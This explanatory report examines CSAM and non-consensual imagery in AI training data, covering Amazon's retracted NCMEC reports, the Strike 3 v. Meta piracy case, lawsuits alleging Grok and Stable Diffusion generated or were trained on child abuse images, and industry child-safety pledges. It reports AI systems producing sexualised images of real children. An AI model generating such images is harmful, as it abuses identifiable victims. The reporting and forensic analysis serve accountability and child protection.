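The 99.6% figure is Amazon's own, and NCMEC could not have checked it from the original reports. The confirmed and rejected files add up to the total, so Amazon put every file into one category or the other. When the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reviewed matches from LAION-5B, it set some aside because its staff could not judge the person's age. Amazon does not explain in its transparency report how its reviewers handled such images. If they counted these images as false positives, the true number of abuse images could be higher than 4,376.

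The count also covers only known images, though the loose threshold should have caught many altered copies of them. LAION's search for exact copies differed too much from Amazon's for a close comparison, but it also found a few thousand matches among billions of links.

Amazon also says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM. This is weak evidence about what the models can do, because the company might not learn of one.

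### What a usable report contains

NCMEC sorts the reports it receives by whether they can help the police. A "referral" has enough information for an investigation, usually including details of the user, the imagery and a possible location for the child or offender. An "informational" report has too little, or concerns a widely shared image that companies have already reported many times. Some police agencies have chosen not to receive informational reports, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*.

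NCMEC told the Senate that none of Amazon's 1.1 million reports gave law enforcement enough information to act on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) quotes NCMEC as saying an Amazon representative described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

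A social media company can usually tell NCMEC which account uploaded a picture. A developer that collected the picture from the web has no account to report, but the picture's web address can lead to one. NCMEC can use the address to ask the site to remove the picture. It sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and sites took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material. The police can ask the site who uploaded the picture, which may lead them to an offender or to a child who is still in danger. Without an address, NCMEC and the police do not know which site to contact, and the picture may stay online after the developer has deleted its own copy.

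Going by what NCMEC found missing from Amazon's reports, a useful report of an image in training data would contain:

- the file, or at least its hash and the known image it matched
- the web addresses of the picture and the page it appeared on, and the file name
- the date on which the crawler copied it
- how close the match was, and whether a person had confirmed it
- a clear statement that the developer found the file in training data and that its model did not generate it

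A web address may no longer work by the time a developer scans an old crawl. It can still help, because the site may have kept records of the upload, and investigators can use the date to identify which records to request.

Amazon told Bloomberg that it could not provide this kind of information "because of how this data is sourced". But in an April 2026 letter to Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that it had identified web addresses for the confirmed images, where available, and given them to NCMEC, so it must have kept some of the addresses or been able to recover them. The limitation seems to have come at least partly from how Amazon had built its system. It also seems to have been avoidable, because McNulty said that other companies' reports included enough detail for NCMEC to pass useful information to the police.

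US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM, but it did not require Amazon to include any of these details. Grassley's March letter quotes NCMEC as saying that the law does not specify what a report must contain. NCMEC supports legislation that would require certain details.

### The revised totals

Amazon retracted the 1,093,671 false reports, and NCMEC's published total for 2025 fell from more than 1.5 million in *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) to more than 400,000 in a later version of *Generative AI (GAI)*.

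| AI-related reports in 2025 | March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million | not listed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | over 12,000 | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 | over 7,000 |
| Attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
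| Use of AI on a CSAM file without a text prompt | over 145,000 | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 | over 200,000 |
| Total | over 1.5 million | over 400,000 |

The categories published in March add up to about 1.43 million, about 70,000 less than the total. The later increase in unclear reports roughly makes up the difference. It also means that NCMEC cannot say what role AI played in about half of the remaining reports. The figure for training data did not change when Amazon retracted its false reports, so it probably does not include Amazon's 4,376 confirmed images.

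The revised total suggests that AI-related reports rose about sixfold from 2024, from 67,000 to 400,000. But the 2024 figure may have the same problem. Amazon's AI account sent 30,759 reports that year, and if NCMEC counted them all as AI-related, they made up nearly half of the total. Reports from everyone else would then have risen about elevenfold. Neither figure measures how much abuse material people make with AI, because the totals also depend on which companies look for it and how they report it.

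Amazon has also changed its procedures. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon's staff now check matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports include the files, their names, web addresses and other context. The committee credits Grassley's inquiry, which began with a letter to Amazon on 8 April. Amazon had finished reviewing more than a million files by 22 April, so it had probably started the review before the letter arrived. Bloomberg's article and NCMEC's complaints may well have influenced Amazon more than the inquiry did.

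The form has been slower to change. NCMEC has started a three-year, $10 million project to rebuild the CyberTipline, with support from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. NCMEC's *Modernizing the CyberTipline* promises faster processing and better identification of urgent cases, but announces no new options for describing AI's role. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus", the phrase it uses for its totals, and to count chatbot cases separately from AI-generated images.

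Since October 2023, NCMEC's form has let companies mark individual files as AI-generated. By the end of 2025, companies had marked only about 11,000 images and videos this way, while NCMEC's own staff had identified 158,000 as AI-generated. More precise options would have made it easier for Amazon to explain its reports, but the low use of this one suggests that many companies would leave them blank.

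### What other developers say about their scans

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data for CSAM, and that they have found possible cases and reported them to NCMEC. Meta said it also scans and would report anything it found, but declined to say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and has not reported any CSAM from its training data. Google and Meta added that they try to make reports from their AI work distinguishable from their other reports.

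None of the four told Bloomberg how many files it had scanned or what threshold it used, so their results cannot be compared with Amazon's. A company might make few reports because its data contains less abuse material, because it trains mostly on text, because people check each match first, or because it uses a stricter threshold and misses more altered copies. NCMEC's descriptions of these reports are hard to reconcile. In January 2026 an official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful" of reports about training data, but NCMEC's March figures show more than 12,000.

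More developers seem to be checking their training data for CSAM. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that many more companies had asked for help with cleaning datasets over the previous year, including some of the largest. Thorn sells detection tools, so it benefits from this demand, though Amazon did not use its technology to scan the training data. Rust-Smith said that anyone who collects enough of the internet will collect CSAM. The results from LAION-5B and Amazon support this, so a developer that trains on billions of web images and finds none should first check whether its scan is working.

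## Strike 3 Holdings v. Meta

Two adult film companies, Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, sued Meta in July 2025, alleging that it downloaded 2,396 of their films through BitTorrent file sharing to train its AI models. Meta denies this, and no court has decided who is right.

The studios valued their claim at more than $359 million, according to McGrady's (2026) *Meta Platforms Shifts Blame to 'Data Engineer' in VMG Lawsuit*. They have since raised the number of films to 2,973, which could bring damages of up to $446 million, according to TorrentFreak's *Meta Confirms 'Data Engineer' is Behind Key IP Address*. Both totals come to $150,000 a film, the most US law allows per work for deliberate infringement.

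### How BitTorrent leaves a trail

BitTorrent lets people copy large files from one another instead of from a central server. The software splits a film into small pieces. A user's computer gets a list of other computers that hold pieces of the film, downloads different pieces from several of them at once, and uploads the pieces it already has. Many users go on uploading after they have the whole film, which is called seeding.

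To exchange pieces, each computer must reveal its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. An investigator can join like any other user and record which addresses supply pieces of a film, and when. Large companies register blocks of addresses in their own names, so a lookup often shows whose network a download came through, but it does not show who was using the computer.

Strike 3 had been recording such data for years. In January 2025 it learned that Meta had admitted, in a lawsuit by book authors, to training on pirated books obtained through BitTorrent. The studios then searched their archive and found 47 addresses identified as Facebook's, according to passages of the complaint quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Strike 3 Holdings sues Meta for copyright infringement of adult videos* (2025). They also looked for other addresses that behaved similarly. The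 U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) gives a total of 6,008 alleged downloads between 2018 and 2025. The last figure in the table is the remainder of that total.

| Addresses | Alleged downloads | Why the studios link them to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 47 corporate addresses | 157 | A lookup listed Meta as the owner |
| One home address | 97 | It belonged to the father of a Meta contractor |
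| About 2,560 other addresses | about 5,750 | Their downloads resembled those from Meta's addresses |

About 96% of the downloads therefore came from addresses that the studios connect to Meta only through patterns of use. If the studios can't establish that connection, most of their claim fails.

### Why the studios suspect a program

To find these patterns, the studios compared 4,866 downloads made from December 2022 to December 2024 of other companies' material, including television, books, games and pornography. On 27 December 2022, for example, one of Meta's addresses downloaded a Dragon Ball film, and some of the other addresses downloaded a Dragon Ball series and a film called *Dragon Wars*. On another day, Meta's addresses and some of the others downloaded eight episodes of the comedy *Ted Lasso* out of order. A viewer would normally start at the beginning, but a program searching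 for words in file names could collect episodes in any order.

The studios also point to addresses that switched to Russian or Chinese files on the same day. They say whoever controlled the addresses seeded 1,335 of the studios' films for at least three days each, which they also take as a sign of automation.

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. "Dragon" is a common word in titles, and a search of thousands of downloads for shared words will find some matches by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when several addresses download obscure Chinese files with nearly identical names on the same day. Running the same search on addresses that could not belong to Meta would help show how many matches occur by chance. Meta objected that the complaint contained no such comparison, and that the studios had looked for patterns in other companies' works rather than in their own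 films.

The complaint gives two motives for Meta to download the films. One is that they would teach a video model about human bodies, movement and sound. The other is that sharing popular films helped Meta download other files faster, because BitTorrent gives faster downloads to users who upload. TorrentFreak's *Tit-For-Tat* describes how the studios use this argument against Meta. In the basic system, the benefit applies to people exchanging the same file, so the studios would need to explain how sharing their films sped up other downloads. If they can, Meta could have had a business reason to download the films even if it never used them for training.

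### Meta's defence

In its October 2025 motion to dismiss, Meta (2025) argued that the 157 downloads through its own addresses were probably for personal use. They averaged about 22 a year, on a network that tens of thousands of employees, as well as contractors and visitors, used every day. Meta said nobody could build a useful video dataset at that rate. It also asked why it would hide most of the alleged downloads behind other companies' addresses but make 157 through its own.

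Meta added that the downloads began in 2018, whereas the complaint dates Meta's research on video generators to 2022. This is a good reply to the claim that Meta wanted the early downloads for a generator, but a weaker one to the studios' wider claim about other models that learn from video, since Meta had released software for recognising actions in videos by 2019.

Meta presented its terms of service, which forbid people to make pornography with its AI models, as a sign that it had no use for adult films. But a company could still train on material that it forbids users to make. For example, a developer might want explicit material to train a filter, as earlier sections described.

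The evidence from the home address is also hard to interpret. The studios say the downloads there stopped when the contractor's work for Meta ended. According to Meta, the studios also say in their complaint that he moved to New York, in which case he would have stopped using his father's connection anyway.

### The June 2026 ruling

On 11 June 2026, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a US judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Lee heard no witnesses and did not find that Meta had downloaded anything.

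Earlier cases had established that owning an IP address does not by itself make someone a plausible infringer, because many people may use the same connection. Lee found that the studios had alleged more. She relied on the apparent coordination between addresses, the oddity of downloading pornography at a workplace, and Meta's known use of six rented cloud networks to download training data through BitTorrent. "It strains credulity to suggest that these correlations are mere coincidence," she wrote. She was referring only to the correlations as the studios had presented them, though the Miami Herald applied the phrase to Meta's whole defence. Lee wrote that it was too early to consider objections to the studios' method.

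Lee also ruled that the studios' complaint did not need to identify any models trained on their films. Meta had argued that it did, as judges had required in cases against Google and the AI company Mosaic. Lee replied that the plaintiffs in those cases had complained about copies made during training, whereas Strike 3 and Counterlife complain about the downloading and uploading, which can infringe copyright whatever happens to the files afterwards. The studios could therefore win without proving that Meta trained any model on pornography.

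Training matters more to one of the studios' alternative claims, which would make Meta responsible for infringement by its employees. For this claim, the studios must show that Meta had a financial interest in the infringement, and Lee accepted their theory that better training data attracts more users to Meta's AI products. The studios also accuse Meta of encouraging its employees to infringe. Under *Cox v. Sony*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision, merely supplying an internet connection would not make Meta liable for this, but Lee found that the alleged use of an algorithm and special cloud networks could.

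### What has emerged since

In its July 2026 answer to the expanded complaint, Meta confirmed part of the story about the home address. TorrentFreak reports that the subscriber's son worked for Meta as a contractor from October 2022 to October 2024 and as a data engineer from April 2025 to May 2026. Meta denies that any employee's use of BitTorrent was connected with its AI research. It admits downloading text datasets through BitTorrent to train its Llama language models, but says the datasets contained no adult films.

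In late August, Strike 3 asked Lee to link the case to a separate one about downloads at the home of a person it identified as a Meta executive. Van der Sar's *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* reports that Strike 3 recorded nearly 20,000 files there. Strike 3 says it first detected infringement at that address a few hours after its lawyer warned Meta about the corporate addresses, and suggests that Meta had moved its downloading to avoid detection. Meta replied that this contradicted the studios' claim that downloads through corporate addresses continued long after the warning. Some of the files were virtual-reality films for Meta's headset, so even if the downloads were for work, they may have been for testing the headset rather than training AI.

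Lee declined to link the cases for now. Van der Sar reports in *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* that Meta now says the person had left the company before the alleged downloads. Strike 3 says it has traced his infringement to several years before he left.

According to an October report to the court described in the same article, Meta's own investigation found five employees who appeared to have viewed or opened the studios' films, and Meta has told Strike 3 that there are others. Meta says that it has no evidence that they used BitTorrent, and that their activity was unauthorised and unrelated to AI training. This gives the personal-use explanation some support, but it comes from Meta, and Strike 3 says the claim is harder to investigate because only its lawyers may see the employees' names.

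Meta also says that most of the 47 corporate addresses belonged to a public internet service that it had bought and then phased out in 2019. That could explain early downloads by strangers, but not the downloads in 2022 and 2023 that Lee attributed to corporate addresses, unless those came from the remaining addresses or the records are wrong. The court has set a jury trial for February 2028.

### Training on a work and pirating it

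US copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that downloading books from pirate libraries and training Llama on them was fair use. Loeb & Loeb's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) notes that he also endorsed a "market dilution" theory that could defeat this defence in later cases. Under this theory, a model can harm authors by producing large numbers of competing works, even if none copies a particular book.

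In *Bartz v. Anthropic* that month, another California judge, William Alsup, separated acquisition from training more clearly. He held that training on books was fair use, but refused to excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Neither ruling binds Lee.

Uploading raises a further question because sharing a pirated copy with strangers does not in itself train a model. In December 2025, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked to add a claim that Meta had contributed to infringement by other BitTorrent users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Ask to Update Meta AI Copyright Suit With Torrent Claim* (2025). Meta has argued that uploading books through BitTorrent is also fair use, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's latest legal wheeze*.

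Fair use would be an awkward defence for Meta against Strike 3. To rely on *Kadrey*, Meta would have to say that it downloaded the films for training, which it denies. So far it has only reserved the right to raise the defence later. If the studios proved that Meta wanted their films for training, that would help to show that the company was responsible for the downloads, but it would also make the case more like *Kadrey*, which Meta won.

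A market dilution argument might help the studios, who predict that Meta's Movie Gen video model could soon produce films in their style. They would still need evidence that Meta's models compete with pornography, which is harder to show if Meta's ban on sexual content works.

### Who owns the right to sue

Copyright in a film covers the recording, not the performers' bodies or their consent. Acting in a film does not normally give someone a share of the copyright. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected an actress's claim to a copyright in her performance, although the film-maker had misled her about the film. If Strike 3 and Counterlife win, the damages will go to the studios, and performers will receive a share only if their contracts provide for one or the studios choose to pay them.

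A creator who films herself usually owns the copyright from the moment she records the video, but under US law she must generally register it before she can sue. If she registers only after the copying begins, she usually cannot claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 or recover her legal fees. She would instead have to prove how much she lost or how much the developer earned from her video, which is very difficult when it was one of millions. The US Copyright Office has a small-claims tribunal that can award up to $30,000, but a defendant can refuse to take part.

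Strike 3 says that it has registered all 2,973 films, and it has far more experience of such cases than any individual creator. The Miami Herald reports that the company has filed more than 21,000 lawsuits, most of which settled within months. One judge called it a "copyright troll" and accused it of treating his court "as an ATM". This record may be a reason to examine its evidence carefully, but its litigation business also produced the archive it used to search for Meta's addresses. A creator whose subscriber leaks a video has no comparable archive, and she cannot see the download if a developer copies the video from an ordinary website.

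### Files without age or consent records

A torrent includes the file's name, its size and hashes for checking that the pieces arrived intact, but no proof of the performers' ages or consent.

The studios allege that a program chose files by words in their names. Such a program could not have separated a studio's films from leaked private videos. One of the words in the studios' exhibit is "teen", which appeared on a single day in the names of both children's cartoons and pornography. Adult studios use the word to advertise performers over 18, so it does not mean that a film is illegal, but it is not evidence of a performer's age either. Lee's order does not suggest that any of the files showed a child being abused.

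A developer that bought a licence from the studio would have a lawful copy and someone to ask for age records, but the performers' consent to training would still be separate.

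## The lawsuits against xAI and Stability AI

Strike 3 could win its case without proving that Meta trained a model on its films. Two proposed class actions in the same federal court, the Northern District of California, also combine claims about training with other claims. Both are mainly about sexual images that AI models allegedly produced, but each also accuses a developer of training on CSAM.

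In March 2026, people who say that abusers turned their ordinary childhood photographs into abuse images sued xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. They added Stability AI as a defendant in July. In August, a survivor of recorded abuse sued xAI separately, alleging that it trained Grok on images of her. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July.

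### Altered childhood photographs

Three teenagers brought the March case. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that a man one of them knew used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls into sexual images, which he shared online. It also alleges "on information and belief", meaning that the lawyers believed it but could not yet prove it, that the app ran on Grok, which xAI licenses to other companies, and that xAI's servers therefore produced, stored and sent the images.

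Three of the 13 claims rely on Masha's Law, which lets people sue over certain federal sexual offences committed against them as children. The offences here are producing, distributing and possessing CSAM. The federal definition of CSAM includes pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears to take part in sexual conduct. The plaintiffs can therefore win these claims without showing what xAI used to train Grok, but they must show that the company acted knowingly.

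The plaintiffs also accuse xAI of benefiting from sex trafficking. Their other claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and unauthorised use of their likenesses. Lieff Cabraser (2026) puts the proposed class at thousands of minors and says the plaintiffs want damages, punitive damages and a court order against xAI.

The design claim depends on the combination problem. The plaintiffs argue that nobody can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from making CSAM too, so xAI should have blocked all sexual images. They also say xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards, such as filtering sexual material out of training data. This is an overstatement, because they acknowledge that xAI apparently instructed Grok not to create CSAM.

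They also contrast xAI too sharply with its rivals. Michigan Public reports that 2025 updates to image tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI let users strip people down to bikinis. But xAI went further by advertising a "spicy" mode for sexual content.

Two more plaintiffs joined in July. One alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her taken when she was about 11. She says that xAI's report to NCMEC contained the original photograph but none of the generated images, and that xAI did not respond when investigators asked for the IP address. The law did not require such details, so the report may have been lawful even though it was of little use.

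### The claim against Stability AI

The three original plaintiffs now say the app used Stability AI's image tools. An app can use several models, so this does not necessarily contradict their earlier claim about Grok. But the change shows how hard it is for someone in a fake image to find out which model made it.

CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of releasing Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that it had trained the model on CSAM. The Stanford study found abuse images in the dataset the company used, but the study was published in December 2023, more than a year after the release. To prove what Stability AI knew in 2022, the plaintiffs would need earlier evidence, such as internal messages. Researchers had warned in 2021 that datasets of this kind could contain abuse images, which helps show that the risk was foreseeable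 but not that the company knew of actual images.

Stability AI has said it trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B. If it kept a list of the pictures it used, an expert could compare the list with the 2,236 links that LAION later removed. A match would show the company had selected an illegal picture, and download records could show whether the picture was still online when the company tried to copy it.

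Even that would not show that the abuse images made the app work, because of the combination problem. The plaintiffs can argue more directly from Stability AI's decision to loosen its filter after users complained about version 2. Lieff Cabraser says the company chose growth over children's safety. Stability AI could reply that app makers can restore a missing ability through further training, but loosening the filter would still have made their work easier.

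The company told NPR that it has robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong." It did not say in the published statement whether its training data contained CSAM. The plaintiffs want damages and better safeguards from both companies, and propose a separate nationwide class for each.

### A survivor sues over known abuse images

The plaintiff in the August lawsuit was pre-school age when a man began abusing her and recording the abuse. Images of it have circulated for about 20 years, and child-protection organisations hold hashes of them. She alleges that Grok generated new abuse images of her and that xAI trained it on the old ones. According to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), she seeks at least $150,000 per violation under Masha's Law and an order to destroy any illegal material xAI holds.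 She also wants the court to stop Grok from producing more.

The Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* notes that earlier plaintiffs had complained about altered non-sexual photographs. Margaret Mabie, one of the survivor's lawyers, says it is often impossible to prove that a generated image shows a real child. She argues that in this case the link to a known series identifies the child.

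xAI did not respond to reporters' questions about the suit. In January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and suggested that users were mainly responsible for what it made. The company has since sued some of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported a case in July against a man accused of using Grok to make CSAM. In late August xAI sued two more men, who face criminal charges, to make them pay the costs of their victims' lawsuits against the company.

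xAI can partly answer the claims about altered photographs by blaming users, who chose the photographs and asked for the changes, but this does not answer the claim about training, because xAI decides what goes into its training data.

Neither class action appears to have produced a ruling yet. A separate case has progressed further in San José, where four people are suing xAI over sexual images that Grok made of them. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI asked the judge to pause that case and move it to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to file lawsuits. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a judge refused both requests, apparently in the same case. xAI may make the same requests in the two class actions, but it would be harder to apply X's terms to someone who never had an account.

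Two state attorneys general also sued several of Musk's companies in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

### From a post on X to a training set

CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that the survivor's lawyers base her training claim on the terms of service. They say the terms treat anything posted on X as training material, so xAI probably took in any CSAM posted there over the past year.

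The terms show that xAI reserved the right to use posts, but they don't show that it used a particular one. *Doe v. xAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which contains an analysis by ChatGPT, reports that under X's policy public posts "may" go to xAI for training. The company could have used only the text, removed the picture with a filter, or trained the chatbot on the post but not the image generator. The picture could also have come from elsewhere. When xAI introduced an image generator called Aurora in December 2024, it said it had trained the model on "billions of examples from the internet".

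The survivor also says that journalists, police and people sending takedown requests have found images of her on xAI's services. If the files were on X, it was an obvious source for xAI. But a file could have entered a model's training data only if it was online when xAI collected that data. If X checked uploads against a hash list, it might have removed the file within seconds, but an altered copy might have stayed up for months. X's records of uploads and removals could show which files were available and when.

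Her remaining evidence is that Grok's pictures allegedly show her. The resemblance alone does little to support the training claim, because Grok can also edit pictures that users supply, as the plaintiffs in the March case say it did. If an offender uploaded an old abuse image, Grok could produce a picture of the survivor even if xAI had never trained it on one.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) used hashes, or digital fingerprints, to identify the generated images, according to the survivor's lawyers. This may suggest that the images were edited from existing ones. Hashes do not normally match different pictures of the same person, so a generated picture that matches an old one is probably an edited version of it. The model could also have memorised the old picture and reproduced it, but an expert would first need to rule out that someone had uploaded that picture.

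Grok's records, if xAI kept them, could do that by showing whether a user had uploaded an abuse image just before Grok made the new one. If the user had entered only text and Grok had produced a close copy of an old picture, memorisation would be much more likely.

### What would prove training

The best evidence would be xAI's record of the files it used to train each model. If xAI stored a hash for every file, an expert could compare those hashes with hashes of the survivor's images without opening any images, as LAION did when it cleaned its dataset. An exact match in the final training set would come close to proving the claim. A match in the raw collection would show only that xAI had copied the image, because a filter might have removed it before training.

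xAI might have trained on resized copies, so finding no exact match would not clear it. A perceptual scan could find many of these copies, but it would need the pictures themselves or perceptual hashes that xAI had already computed. The destruction order the survivor wants could also destroy her evidence. The court could prevent this by having an authorised body record the files' hashes, dates and sources before xAI deletes them.

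If the records no longer exist, experts could test the model. xAI described Aurora as autoregressive, which means that it builds a picture piece by piece and predicts each piece from the ones before. For an existing picture divided into pieces *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, an expert could calculate the model's average prediction error:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

The model gives each correct piece a probability *p*, and the picture's score, *L*, falls as those probabilities rise. Training on a picture tends to lower its score, but some pictures, such as one that is mostly blank wall, score low because they are easy to predict. The expert would therefore need to compare the picture with similar ones that the model could not have seen. Police might hold some that never circulated online.

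If one in 100 of these unseen pictures scores below a chosen threshold and the expert tests 200 of the survivor's images, about two would fall below it by chance. Two low scores would therefore not be evidence of training, but 50 would be hard to explain unless the model was trained on the images or close copies of them. If none scored low, xAI might still have trained on them, because a picture that appears once among billions may leave no measurable trace.

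The test would also have to use the right model, since xAI has released several. The abuse images would have to stay with people who can lawfully handle them, so xAI might need to give those people access to the model. Scoring existing pictures would avoid generating new ones. Asking the model to produce the survivor's image would be a more direct test, but it would create CSAM if it succeeded.

Even if the survivor proved that xAI trained on the material, she might not win a possession claim under Masha's Law, because she would also have to show that the company knew it had the material. Evidence that xAI ignored a warning or decided not to scan its data could be as important as the hash match. Her claim about the images Grok generated does not depend on proving any of this.

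### When a model's outputs become training data

The survivor also alleges that xAI trained Grok on sexual images that Grok itself had generated. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) describes a feared cycle in which a user asks Grok to alter a photograph, Grok posts the altered image on X, and xAI collects the post to train its next model. That model may be better at producing such images, and users may post more of them.

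Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports the allegation that xAI reuses these images to train Grok. The accounts published so far cite no training record that would prove it, and the terms of service show only that it could happen.

The number of images makes the possibility serious. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. If all 23,000 entered a training set of three billion pictures, they would make up about one in 130,000, roughly 45 times the share of validated abuse images in LAION-5B. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the group counted sexualised pictures, many of which may not legally be CSAM.

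These images could also undo earlier filtering. A developer that had kept pictures of children apart from sexual content would be adding pictures that combine the two. Hash lists would miss most of them because they are new.

xAI should find it easier to exclude Grok's outputs from its training data than to exclude old abuse images found on the web, because its own servers generate Grok's outputs. It could leave out everything Grok's account posts. It could also compute a perceptual hash of each picture when Grok generates it, and use the hashes to recognise many of the copies that users save and repost. It would still need a classifier to detect heavily altered copies and pictures from other companies' generators.

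Images can also enter the training data without anyone posting them. According to the ChatGPT analysis, SpaceXAI states in its guidance that it may train on consumers' prompts as well as Grok's responses. If prompts include uploaded pictures, a photograph of a child that a man gives Grok in private could become training data, along with the sexual image Grok makes from it. The child did not accept the company's terms, even if the man did.

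## What developers have pledged and disclosed

xAI describes its training data only in general terms, so the plaintiffs suing it have to guess at much of what the data contains. In April 2024, ten companies, including several of xAI's competitors, publicly agreed to the Safety by Design principles, a set of child-safety commitments that Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human drew up with AI developers.

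The principles apply to a model's training, release and maintenance. They concern children, so a company could keep every promise and still train on an adult performer's leaked videos. In 2024, the White House announced a separate set of voluntary commitments that dealt with image-based sexual abuse more broadly.

### The promises about training data

Under the text that Thorn (2024) published, companies should avoid data with a known risk of containing CSAM or child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), or at least reduce that risk. CSEM is a broader category that can include clothed pictures of children in sexualised poses. Companies also promise to find and remove both kinds of material and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities.

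Signatories also promise to address the risk of "having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content" in data for image, video and audio generators. This is looser than the advice in Thorn's accompanying paper, which is to keep the two apart. A company that trained on both and then blocked abusive requests could argue that it had addressed the risk. Neither the promise nor the advice covers text.

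Some companies softened the promises further when they announced them. Meta (2024) said it would apply the principles "as appropriate". OpenAI promised on its website to source data responsibly and to remove and report abuse material, but its version of the data principle does not mention children alongside adult content.

### Who signed

The large signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. CivitAI, the model-sharing site, and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, also signed in April 2024. Invoke, an image-generation company, joined that July.

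xAI, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX image models, are not on Thorn's list. Black Forest Labs matters more than its size might suggest, because Mistral offers its users image generation through that company's models. Mistral's customers can therefore get pictures from a model whose developer never made the promise.

A company may follow the principles without signing them. Runway, which released Stable Diffusion 1.5, is not on the list either, but McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the company's approach "closely aligns" with the principles. Unlike the signatories, Runway has not agreed to report its progress to anyone.

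Thorn found no gap between what CivitAI promised about training data and what it reported doing, because CivitAI trains no models of its own. Its users, however, had uploaded models trained on performers' pictures. CivitAI's separate promise about hosting concerns models that produce CSAM, so it doesn't help those performers.

### What the signatories reported

In *Safety by Design* (2025), Rebecca Portnoff and Michael Simpson of Thorn collected the companies' accounts of the year to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, point to reports they had already published, or do both. On training data, Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only linked to their own reports. OpenAI answered in one sentence that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content, and reduces its processing of personal data.

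Google gave more detail. It said that it uses hash matching and child-safety classifiers, and that it filters its data at several stages of preparation. It also said that many of its datasets come from services with their own protections, such as Google Search, which removed more than a million web addresses for CSAM in 2024. Google still found "a number of instances" of CSAM in its training datasets in 2025 and reported them to NCMEC. It did not disclose the number or the sources.

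Meta said that it filters all its datasets for CSAM images and videos, except those that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms that it believes already use industry-standard protections. To judge a platform, it considers factors such as whether the terms of service forbid CSAM and whether the platform publicly says that it looks for and removes such material.

The second exception is a weakness. Almost every large platform forbids CSAM and says it removes it, yet the abuse images in LAION-5B came partly from mainstream social media and blogging services. Running a hash scan on those datasets as well would cost Meta little compared with training a model.

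Anthropic was the most candid about unfinished work. A year after signing, it was still setting up hash matching and had only begun to apply a general NSFW filter to images from web crawls. It also said it was adopting measures against NCII, which none of the other large developers mentioned in their answers about data. In that period Anthropic released no models that produced images, video or audio, so the combination problem was less pressing for it. By January 2026 it had told Bloomberg that it scanned its training data.

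Mistral said its classifiers remove all nudity before training and that it avoids websites known for illegal or problematic content. It also reported checking 100% of its datasets for CSAM and CSEM. But Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that this figure refers to the nudity filter, which can miss a clothed child in a sexualised pose. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a blog post on the same year's results, warns that general adult-content filters may also miss CSAM itself, because abusers often produce it cheaply and try to hide where they made it.

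Metaphysic was the only company to describe separating sexual content from depictions of children. Its software recognises sexual content with about 95% accuracy but is worse at estimating age. The company gets all its footage from film studios, has people review every item, and requires the studios to obtain consent from those shown for the footage and anything derived from it. This comes much closer than a web crawl to respecting the separate permissions that performers might want to give. Metaphysic can do this because it works with footage from a few clients instead of billions of files from strangers.

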